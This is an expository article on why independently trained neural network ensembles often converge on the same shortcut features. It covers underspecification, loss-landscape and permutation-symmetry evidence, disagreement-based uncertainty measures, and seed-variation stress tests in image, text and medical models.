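# Why independently trained neural ensembles converge on the same shortcut features

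## Ensembles, shortcuts and what disagreement is meant to measure

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately on the same data and used together. Averaging their predictions tends to give a more accurate answer than a single network would, and comparing the predictions gives a rough sign of how much to trust that answer. When members predict different labels for an input, engineers commonly conclude that the training data did not determine the correct label. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data did determine it, because all the members may rely on the same superficial feature of the training data. If they do, they will agree on new inputs even where the data supported another answer equally well.

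*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) sets out the standard recipe for an ensemble of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps until the network gives high probability to the correct labels. The ensemble contains several networks, five by default, which start from different random weights and go through the training examples in different random orders. Each network trains on the whole dataset. Bagging, an older technique, gives each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. The ensemble classifies a new input by averaging the probabilities its networks assign to each label. On ImageNet,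 a large collection of labelled photographs, one network chose the wrong label 22.2% of the time and an ensemble of five did so 19.1% of the time.

The same experiments tested networks trained on handwritten digits with images of letters, which belonged to none of the ensemble's classes. The averaged predictions grew less certain as the number of members increased, which is the desired behaviour. Members agreed most on the letter I because it resembles the digit 1, which they had learned, although "1" was the wrong answer.

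Ten years on, deep ensembles remain the de facto gold standard for quantifying uncertainty, according to Gillis and Trappenberg's survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), which also reports that ensembles of five members are still common. Engineers use the members' disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs, decide when a system should abstain, and choose which examples people should label.

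The members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random seed, which fixes each network's starting weights, the order in which it receives the training data and, in some recipes, which parts of the network are randomly switched off at each training step (dropout). How much a new seed changes depends on the recipe. The medical-imaging study *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) used 50 networks per setting that all began from the same pretrained weights, except for a randomly initialised last layer. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights, only the data order or only the dropout varied. Varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement.

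### Shortcuts and a running example

A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not when people use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind. When stars and moons could appear anywhere, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all work on images like those in the training set, so testing on such images doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Which of these rules counts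 as a shortcut depends on what the designer intended.

Coloured digits make a convenient running example. Suppose the task is to label handwritten digits as "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9), and every low digit in the training set is red and every high digit green. A network can then label the training set perfectly from colour or from shape. Three kinds of test input matter:

| Test input | Label from a network that relies on colour | Label from a network that relies on shape |
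|---|---|---|
| Cues agree: a red 3 | low | low |
| Conflict input: a green 3 | high | low |
| Cue-absent input, with no colour: a grey 3 | training gives no guidance | low |

A conflict input is one on which two cues that always went together in training point to different labels. A cue-absent input lacks the cue that the members rely on. If every member relies on colour, they will all label the green 3 "high", and we can't tell from their agreement that shape would have served just as well in training. On the grey 3 the same members may contradict one another, because training did not determine their output when colour is missing. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) reported a similar result in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*. They trained ensembles of three on digits in three colours, one for each label, and tested them on colourless zeros, a digit they had left out of training. For most of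 these images the members gave different labels, each with near-full confidence. Disagreement on a cue-absent input is therefore poor evidence that the members learned different cues. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that members need not disagree if they all settle on the same shortcut-driven mapping.

The coloured-digit task comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), but in the original version, unlike the running example, colour predicted the label better than shape did. The label matched the digit's shape 75% of the time, while colour matched the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in another. Networks with ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on a test set that reversed the link between colour and label. A network that received only greyscale images scored about 73% on both. These results show how heavily networks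 use colour when it is the better predictor, but not what they do when two cues are equally good.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built the balanced version. Their training set, which they call "diagonal", contains only the cells in a grid of all colours against all shapes where the two correspond, so each cue alone predicts every label. The rest of the grid supplies conflict inputs. To find out what a network relies on, they score it on the whole grid twice, once with colour as the correct answer and once with shape. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% on the colour test. With two labels, it scores 50% on the shape test because the cues agree in only half the grid.

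### Underspecification and the near-optimal set

Training on the diagonal digits is a clear case of underspecification, in which many different predictors do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into wide use. The paper distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favour the shortcut and the intended predictor would lose accuracy by ignoring it. The original coloured digits are an example of structural failure. In an underspecified problem, the intended predictor is as accurate as the alternatives, so ordinary evaluation can't identify it.

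The near-optimal set, which much of the literature calls the Rashomon set, contains every predictor in a model class whose expected loss on the training distribution is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest loss the class allows. For the diagonal digits, it contains predictors that rely on colour, on shape, and on various mixtures of the two. Scimeca and colleagues prove that the pure colour solutions and the pure shape solutions do not overlap, because a predictor of both kinds would have to give a green 3 two labels at once, one for its colour and one for its shape.

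The near-optimal set is easy to confuse with the distribution over predictors that a training recipe samples from, and with the handful of ensemble members that someone actually trained. A predictor's place in the set depends only on its accuracy, so the set can include predictors that the recipe never produces. The distribution describes how often the recipe returns each predictor across all possible seeds, and the trained members are a few draws from it.

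Suppose a recipe produces a shape-reliant network for a share q of seeds and a colour-reliant one for the rest. The chance that all five members of an ensemble rely on colour is (1 − q)⁵, which is 3% if q is one half, 59% if q is one in ten, and 95% if q is one in a hundred. Training more members helps in these cases. A 95% chance of including at least one shape-reliant network requires 29 members if q is one in ten and 299 if q is one in a hundred. If q is zero, no number of members is enough, even though the shape-reliant predictor is as accurate as the others.

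*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) explains that for some simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees, researchers can list all the near-optimal models. For neural networks they have to search for them, for instance by deliberately perturbing the weights. Changing the seed is a weaker method that produces some near-optimal models as a by-product. The number of good models a training recipe produces is also a poor guide to how different they are. In the experiments of Apicella and colleagues, varying only the data order or the dropout tended to produce more networks close to the best accuracy, and those networks tended to agree with each other more.

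### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is pairwise disagreement: the share of inputs on which two members predict different labels, averaged over all pairs of members. It ignores how confident the members are. The common alternative works with their probabilities and uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. A prediction that puts everything on one label has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two labels has 1 bit. The mutual information of an ensemble on a given input is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

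I = H(average of p₁ … p_M) − average of H(p₁) … H(p_M)

Here p₁ to p_M are the members' predictions and H is entropy. The subtraction is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The second term represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy or smudged inputs that leave every member's prediction uncertain however much data it was trained on. The difference represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data could in principle remove.

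Take five fully confident members and the green 3. Each member's own entropy is zero, so only the averaged prediction counts. If all five answer "high", the average is 100% "high" and the mutual information is 0 bits. If four answer "high" and one "low", the average is 80% to 20%, and the mutual information is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

In that case 4 of the 10 pairs differ, so pairwise disagreement on this input is 0.4. A split of three to two gives an entropy of 0.97 bits and a pairwise disagreement of 0.6.

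Members can often disagree on labels even when mutual information is low. Suppose three members give "high" a probability of 60% and the other two give it 40%. Six of the ten pairs still predict different labels, but the mutual information drops to about 0.03 bits because each member is nearly undecided. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known weakness: mutual information can stay low when the members' predictions are diffuse, even if they differ. Comparing results from studies that use different measures therefore requires some care.

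The choice of inputs matters more than the choice of measure. An ordinary test set for the coloured digits contains only red low digits and green high ones. A colour-reliant member and a shape-reliant member label every one the same way, so their pairwise disagreement is zero even though they have learned different rules. Exposing the difference requires a stress test, which uses inputs unlike those in the ordinary test set to reveal which cues a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues describe several forms. One can compare accuracy across subgroups of the data, measure accuracy on a shifted dataset such as one of green 3s, or alter a single input (repaint the same 3) and check whether the prediction changes.

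Some recent papers examine how much epistemic uncertainty ensembles capture. *Position* (2025) compares them with a reference that also varies the data, using 20 resamples and 10 networks, and finds that ensembles underestimate the total because they capture only the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that this randomness appears to be the larger part. In language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part visible to ensembles and a part that is not, and finds that the visible share grows with scale. However, resampling does not remove the shortcut in the coloured digits example. Every resample still pairs red with low digits and green with high ones, so a training recipe that always settles on colour will continue to do so.

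### Inductive ambiguity

Safety researchers became interested in the problem because they would like a system to detect when its training has not determined what people want, and to ask them. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, whose builders found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones under cloud. They discuss "knows what it knows" learning, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when all of them agree. Given a bright picture of an American tank, a learner with both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would request a label from a person. Efficient methods of this kind exist only for simple classes of hypotheses,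 and their guarantees require the set to include a correct hypothesis from the start. When the hypotheses are neural networks, an ensemble is a natural stand-in for that set. But if every member has learned brightness, they will all agree on the bright picture and the system will not request a label.

Researchers differ on whether agreement among members shows that the data determine the answer. Some hold that training from different seeds produces substantially different functions, which would make agreement informative. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained networks rely on shortcuts to different degrees. Others argue that nearly all members learn the same cue because of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive cue and ignore more complex ones. If so, the members should all confidently label the green 3 "high".

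## The view that random seeds find different functions

If different seeds find different functions, ensemble members that agree on an image have reached the same label in different ways. Such agreement would be surprising if the data did not determine the label. The main evidence that different seeds find different functions comes from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), which compared separately trained networks with variations on a single trained network. Its explanation of why ensembles work well is still the standard one, and Gillis and Trappenberg repeat it in their 2026 survey.

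### The loss landscape

The loss landscape is a way of picturing training. Each point on it is one possible setting of a network's weights, so it has as many dimensions as the network has weights. The height at each point is the loss, which measures how badly the network fits the training data. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it settles in a low region, called a basin. The landscape has many basins, and the seed determines which one the network ends up in.

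Earlier work had shown that a straight line between two separately trained networks usually passes through a region of high loss, while a curved path of almost constant loss connects them. Fort and colleagues built such a path and compared the predictions of the networks along it. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, but the predictions changed. Two networks can therefore compute different functions even when a continuous path of equally good networks connects them. For this reason, Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, whatever weights produce it.

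Fort and colleagues wanted to explain why deep ensembles outperformed Bayesian neural networks, which have a stronger theoretical basis. A Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to different settings of the weights, but practical methods for doing this mostly find one solution and describe the region around it. Fort and colleagues proposed that these methods capture variation within that one region, or mode, while an ensemble samples several modes.

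### The experiments

Fort and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained three kinds of network on it: a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and a residual network (a deeper design) with 90%. They repeated some of the tests with a residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with a larger one on ImageNet.

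"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared snapshots from a single training run with the end points of different runs. It compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and functions by how often their predictions disagreed on test images. Snapshots from the same run were similar on both measures. Networks from different runs had nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed much more often. Both the starting weights and the order of the data contributed to these differences, but the starting weights mattered more.

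The next question was whether one trained network could supply the same variety more cheaply. Fort and colleagues tried four ways of generating new networks from a finished one:

- moving its weights in a random direction
- switching off random parts of it (dropout)
- drawing each weight separately from a bell curve fitted to its recent values during training (a diagonal Gaussian)
- drawing the weights together, so as to preserve the main directions in which they had recently moved (a low-rank Gaussian)

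Any network can be made to disagree with a good one by damaging it, so a fair comparison has to take accuracy into account. Fort and colleagues plotted each new network's accuracy against its diversity, which they defined as

diversity = (share of images on which it differs from the original network) / (1 − its accuracy).

The diversity score divides the share of images on which a network differs from the original by the network's error rate, so a network that is 90% accurate and differs on 8% of images would score 0.8. The four sampling methods produced more diverse networks mainly by making them less accurate. Independent runs were about as accurate as the original and much more diverse. The gap widened on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Even so, independent runs were less diverse than Fort and colleagues calculated for networks with unrelated errors.

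The contrast was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. For each method, they took five networks and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. When averaged over the members, it equals the mutual information defined earlier. Independent runs scored 0.384, snapshots from one run 0.153, random directions 0.155, the low-rank Gaussian 0.087 and the diagonal Gaussian 0.034.

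Cyclical sampling raises and lowers the learning rate (the size of the training steps) several times within one run so that the network can leave one solution and settle into another. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from successive cycles were also less diverse than networks from separate runs.

These results strongly suggest that changing the seed is a better source of variety than perturbing one solution, but they support a weaker conclusion about what the data leave undetermined because of issues with the weights, the test images and the comparison itself.

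### Distant weights can compute the same function

The perpendicular weights are the least convincing part of the evidence. Two random lists of a million numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so we would expect separate random starts to give a low cosine similarity. Permutation symmetry is a more specific problem. Suppose one unit in a hidden layer responds to red and another to curved strokes. If we swap the two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, the network gives exactly the same output for every image, although its list of weights has changed.

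In general, let W₁ be the matrix of weights leading into a layer, b₁ the layer's constant terms, W₂ the matrix leading out, and P any matrix that reorders the units. The replacement

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

leaves the function unchanged because PᵀP is the identity. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet50, a common image network. Two members could have very different weights and differ only in the order of their units.

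Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that something close to this happens in practice. According to their conjecture, most solutions that ordinary training finds would lie in a single basin if we reordered their units suitably. The test is to draw a straight line between two networks A and B and measure the loss barrier,

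barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (average loss of A and B).

Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that match the units of one network to those of another, often within seconds. After matching, the barrier between separately trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 fell to zero when the networks were wide enough, but a barrier remained at standard widths. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

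According to *BUMP* (2026), the zero-barrier residual networks were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline and used a particular kind of normalisation. Other researchers have since extended the finding to networks with other normalisation or none, and in 2025 to transformers, with a broader class of symmetries. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence concerns pairs of networks. A reordering that aligns network A with B need not align it with C, so the evidence doesn't yet show that all the solutions share one basin. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) found that a notable barrier remained between convolutional networks after reordering. Training with large learning rates seemed to reach a genuinely diverse set of solutions.

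*On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) notes that earlier work on the loss landscape, including attempts to explain ensembles, had not accounted for permutation symmetries. This is a fair criticism of evidence that seeds find different functions when that evidence comes from comparing weights. It doesn't affect evidence from comparing predictions, because reordering a network's units doesn't change its predictions. If two networks disagree on an image, they compute different functions. Two networks with no loss barrier between them may still compute different functions, since the loss can stay low along a path while the predictions change. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) therefore looks for "functional collapse", in which members compute nearly the same function whatever their weights, by measuring disagreement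 on familiar and unfamiliar images.

One finding from this work counts against the idea that different seeds cover the full range of solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss solutions that no reordering of units could connect without a loss barrier. They concluded that the connections they found between trained networks arise because the training method favours certain solutions among those the architecture allows.

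### Different predictions and different cues

The members do disagree on test images, but this doesn't show that they rely on different cues. Two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so if each is 90% accurate, they differ on at most 20% of the images. A shortcut that works throughout the test set causes no errors there, and so no disagreement.

A colour-reliant network and a shape-reliant network agree on all the ordinary coloured digits, whereas two colour-reliant networks might disagree on a few with faint or brownish ink. The pair that shares a cue would then disagree more on ordinary digits.

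Fort and colleagues also tested their networks on corrupted photographs, with 19 kinds of damage at up to five levels of severity. The advantage of independent runs grew as the images became less like the training data. However, noise and blur degrade many cues at once, whereas a green 3 sets one cue against another. The house numbers are closer to the grey 3, on which members that share a cue may still disagree. The score of 0.384 is good evidence that an ensemble can detect unfamiliar images, but weak evidence about whether its members would disagree on a conflict input.

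The comparison with dropout and Gaussian sampling has a similar limitation. Suppose a training recipe always produces networks that rely on colour but differ in how they treat faint ink, odd backgrounds and unfamiliar objects. An ensemble of separate runs could easily outperform every method that samples around one solution and still contain no network that relies on shape. To show that seeds cover the near-optimal set, one would have to compare them with a reference known to include the predictors in question.

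### Bayesian and frequentist readings

One possible reply is that theory gives ensembles a better claim to coverage than these experiments do. In Bayesian statistics, the ideal prediction averages over all settings of the weights w, with each setting weighted by its probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

The probabilities p(w | D) are called the posterior. They combine a prior, which expresses how plausible each setting was before training, with how well the setting fits the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a deep ensemble approximates this average. They think it can do so better than Bayesian methods that describe only one basin, because the ensemble's members come from several.

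With the coloured digits, the colour rule and the shape rule fit every training image equally well, so the data never change their relative probability. If we consider only these two rules and the shape rule has a prior probability of 30%, its posterior probability is still 30% after a million images. The ideal average would therefore give "low" a 30% probability for the green 3. An ensemble approximates that answer only if about three in ten seeds produce a shape-reliant network. If every seed produces a colour-reliant network, the ensemble will be almost certain of "high".

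Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) show in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. That prior is a mixture of point masses, meaning that it puts all its probability on a few isolated settings of the weights. This justifies averaging the members but not being confident that they are representative, because the prior gives no probability to any predictor that training did not produce.

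The frequentist approach asks instead how much the predictions would change if we repeated the whole procedure, including the collection of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, from October 2025, estimates this by randomly reweighting the training examples many times and training an ensemble on each version. The total uncertainty then splits into a part that comes from the random seeds and a part that comes from changes in the data. The study compares the two parts on four tasks:

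| Task | Data part, relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble's estimate, relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |

On these figures, the seeds account for roughly 90% of the measured uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and 60% on the skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble captures most of the uncertainty due to seeds and ranks inputs by uncertainty in nearly the same order. The study suggests that engineers may reduce uncertainty more by enlarging the ensemble than by adding data.

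This is good evidence that varying the seed matters more than resampling the same kind of data, but it doesn't show that the two together account for everything the data leave open. The supporting theorems assume that the model class contains the true relationship and that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that enough data would single out one setting. The study acknowledges that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks, and underspecification directly violates identifiability. The theory also implies that epistemic uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, but the ambiguity between colour and shape doesn't shrink at all as n grows.

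Disagreement also fails to reveal an error that all the members share. *Position* shows this with synthetic data that contain almost no noise. Where the ensemble's predictions were systematically off, the members still agreed closely, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The error appeared in the estimate of data noise instead. A shared shortcut could be worse, because members that rely on colour and fit their training data perfectly would show little uncertainty of either kind.

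### When disagreement equals error

The most striking result in favour of ensembles comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which found that pairs of networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagreed on unlabelled test images at a rate close to their test error. In one experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed with each other on 30.7% of the test images. The error rate alone does not guarantee this, because two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from none of the images to about 67% of them.

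If the result held everywhere, one could estimate how often a system is wrong without labelling any new data. Jiang and colleagues prove that it holds on average when the ensemble is calibrated on the test inputs. With two labels, calibration means that if we collect all the inputs to which a share c of the members give the label "high", then a share c of those inputs really are high. The proof is short:

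- Two randomly chosen members disagree on such an input with probability c(1 − c) + (1 − c)c = 2c(1 − c).
- A share c of these inputs are high, and a random member gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − c. The other 1 − c are low, and it gets each of them wrong with probability c. The expected error is again 2c(1 − c).

The two quantities match at every level of c, so they match overall. When calibration is imperfect, the gap between them is at most the calibration error.

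The argument requires calibration on the test inputs, though those inputs needn't resemble the training data. A shared shortcut breaks that calibration. Suppose every member relies on colour, shape determines the correct label, and we test only on conflict inputs. All the members label the green 3 "high", so c is 1, and calibration would require every such digit to be high. They are all low, so the error is 100% even though the disagreement is zero.

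We can also work out what happens if some seeds produce shape-reliant networks. As before, let q be the share that do. On conflict inputs, a random member is wrong with probability 1 − q, and two random members disagree with probability 2q(1 − q):

| Share of seeds that rely on shape (q) | Error on conflict inputs | Disagreement on conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 18% |
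| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The disagreement and error columns match only when the seeds split evenly between the two cues or all rely on shape. If few seeds rely on shape, disagreement is much lower than the error. Testing on ordinary images would not reveal this, because the ensemble is perfectly calibrated on them in every row.

Jiang and colleagues saw milder failures on real images. They trained networks on one style of image and tested them on another, using PACS, a dataset of the same seven classes shown as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. Calibration can therefore hold when the inputs change, but we can't predict from these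 results which changes will preserve it.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, examined the calibration condition with an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration deteriorated as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on a related dataset that mixes in images from another source. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which suggests that disagreement is often a useful warning even when the theorem doesn't apply. Their more basic objection is that the method is circular. Jiang and colleagues accept that checking calibration on new inputs requires labels, unless the ensemble is already known to be calibrated on them, but anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly.

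## Identically trained models rely on shortcuts to different degrees

Disagreement on test images does not reliably show whether two networks rely on different cues. D'Amour and colleagues therefore went beyond the ordinary test set to check whether networks that differ only in their seed behave differently in the situations where people would use them. Their study, posted in 2020 and published in its final version in 2022, covers photographs, medical images, text, health records and genetics. In every area, the seed or some equally minor choice affected behaviour that matters in practice. Usually the networks differed in how sensitive they were to a change or how much they relied on a dubious cue.

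### The protocol

The researchers train many networks with the same recipe but different seeds, and confirm that they do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They then put every network through the same stress tests.

Some variation is inevitable, so they check that it is large compared with the variation on ordinary data and that it can't be predicted from the networks' accuracy on that data. They also check that it reflects real differences between the networks and not luck with a small test set.

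The simplest example in the study contains no neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). It has two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average duration D of an infection. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

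dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days fits the data, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. About 30% of the population would be infected at the peak of the epidemic in the first case, and less than 5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early data by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The forecast depended on the starting value of D, and drawing the starting values from a different distribution changed the spread of forecasts. If every run had started near D = 10, the forecasts would have agreed closely, even though the data would have constrained the answer no better.

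### Photographs and medical images

For photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which damages the test images with effects such as pixelation, motion blur and changes in contrast, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on clean images. A network's accuracy on one kind of damage also did not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

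The team repeated the tests with 30 BiT networks, which are larger models trained first on 300 million other images and then on ImageNet, a second stage called fine-tuning. Only the fine-tuning seed varied, but the pattern was similar. Pretraining on a large dataset had not removed the differences between seeds.

These results show that seeds affect how accurate a network is on damaged images, but not which cues are responsible. Networks might differ on pixelated images because some rely more on fine texture, but accuracy figures alone can't rule out other reasons.

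The medical experiments were smaller, with ten networks screening photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The stress test used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance on these images varied more between seeds than expected from the ordinary tests.

Another ten networks identified skin conditions from photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable, but their accuracy within each skin type varied on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Small groups give noisy estimates, and the variation looked systematic only for type IV (p = 0.03). In four tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

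D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that both medical systems were research precursors that the team had validated only on randomly held-out data. Medical reporting guidelines already ask for external validation (testing on data from another source), and the experiments show what can go wrong without it.

### Gender, hospital routines and degrees of reliance

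The text experiments come closer to measuring reliance on a particular cue. They used BERT, a language model that engineers fine-tune for specific tasks. The team pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, producing 100 networks for each task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared a sentence about someone in a given occupation with similar sentences about a man and about a woman. A network that rates a sentence about a nurse as closer to the one about a woman is using a link between gender and occupation. Across many occupations, the correlation between this difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 in some networks to 0.7 in others.

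A network's accuracy on the task was only weakly related to this correlation, so BERT could learn the task well without relying heavily on gender. The pretraining seed also had an effect that persisted after fine-tuning. If an ensemble is built by fine-tuning a single pretrained model several times, all its members therefore inherit the result of one pretraining run.

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 also means every network showed the link to some extent. Members that rely on a shortcut to different degrees may still give the same answer. In the coloured-digit example, suppose two members use both cues to label the green 3, adding up the evidence for "high" as log-odds. Shape contributes −1 in both, while colour contributes +2 in one and +4 in the other. The totals are +1 and +3, or probabilities of 73% and 95%. Both members answer "high", and their mutual information is only about 0.07 bits. They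 would predict different labels only if one gave colour less weight than shape.

The study's health-record models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. Medical records contain physiological signals, such as blood test results, and operational ones, such as the time of day when staff order the tests. Operational signals can predict illness in one hospital and fail in another with different routines. The researchers compared 15 models that differed in both the seed and the type of recurrent unit, the component that carries information forward through a patient's history. They then altered the timing of the records and the pattern of laboratory tests.

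At a given time of day, the models' original scores for separating cases from other patients had a spread of about 1.2 points. After both changes, the spread was about 1.7 points, a modest increase that a hospital looking only at overall performance might not notice. The number of individual risk decisions that flipped when the records changed also varied by model.

### Structural and underspecified failure

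D'Amour and colleagues expect models trained with different seeds to fail alike when the failure is structural, but to vary when it comes from underspecification, because something arbitrary determined which of several equally accurate predictors each training run produced. A structural failure calls for different data or a different training objective, whereas underspecification may only need an extra requirement that selects among those predictors.

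Variation between seeds is good evidence of underspecification. If two networks have the same accuracy on ordinary data but behave differently on a stress test, the ordinary data can't have determined that behaviour. Underspecification is still possible when seeds agree. Models may all fail alike because the failure is structural, or because the training recipe produces the same shortcut every time even though an equally accurate alternative exists. Telling these cases apart requires finding that alternative.

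D'Amour and colleagues call variation between seeds a "conservative indicator" because training with a set of different seeds produces only some of the possible near-optimal models. For instance, ten seeds will usually miss a kind of network that the training recipe produces once in a hundred runs.

On pixelated images, the mean accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 networks fell 56.2 points, from 75.9% to 19.7%, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of the 50 to score about 25%. Changing the seed made a measurable difference, but all the networks handled pixelation badly.

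The networks' errors must also overlap, because two networks that each label 19.7% of the images correctly are both wrong on at least 60.6% of them. They could still choose different wrong labels, so we can't infer from this how often they disagree. Accuracy also fell steeply on ObjectNet, where the seeds differed less than on pixelated images.

Pixelation left enough information to label many of the images, since the BiT networks did much better on them. But BiT is larger and trained on far more data, so its results don't prove that the recipe missed an equally accurate ResNet-50 that could have used that information. The shared part of the drop could be structural, a consistent bias of the training method, or both.

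### Later evidence from medical imaging

Studies from 2026 repeat the comparison on other medical tasks. The spread between seeds again widens on unfamiliar data, and the shared drop is again several times larger than the spread.

In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to grade diabetic eye disease on images from the APTOS collection and tested them on images from another collection, Messidor-2. They measured agreement with the reference grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The networks averaged 0.882 on APTOS images (standard deviation 0.009) and 0.410 on Messidor-2 images (standard deviation 0.057).

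Depending on the seed, the four networks detected between 16% and 35% of the Messidor-2 images that showed disease serious enough for referral. A hospital that happened to deploy the best network would catch about twice as many cases as one that deployed the worst. But even the best network missed almost two thirds of the cases, after detecting 93% on APTOS. Together, the best and worst networks detected at most 51% of the cases, so an ensemble of the two would have given false reassurance on many of the rest.

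Boumeshed and colleagues found that their main network assigned 86% of the Messidor-2 images to the healthy grade, although only 58% belonged there. Adjusting the cut-off points between grades using labelled Messidor-2 images raised kappa from 0.455 to 0.583, still far below the network's score on APTOS. In a separate check, they swapped the red and blue channels, and kappa on Messidor-2 fell to 0.074. The network clearly depended on colour, but this doesn't establish that colour caused the original drop, because the original test used the same channel order as training. The two collections also differ in their patients, cameras and possibly grading rules, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

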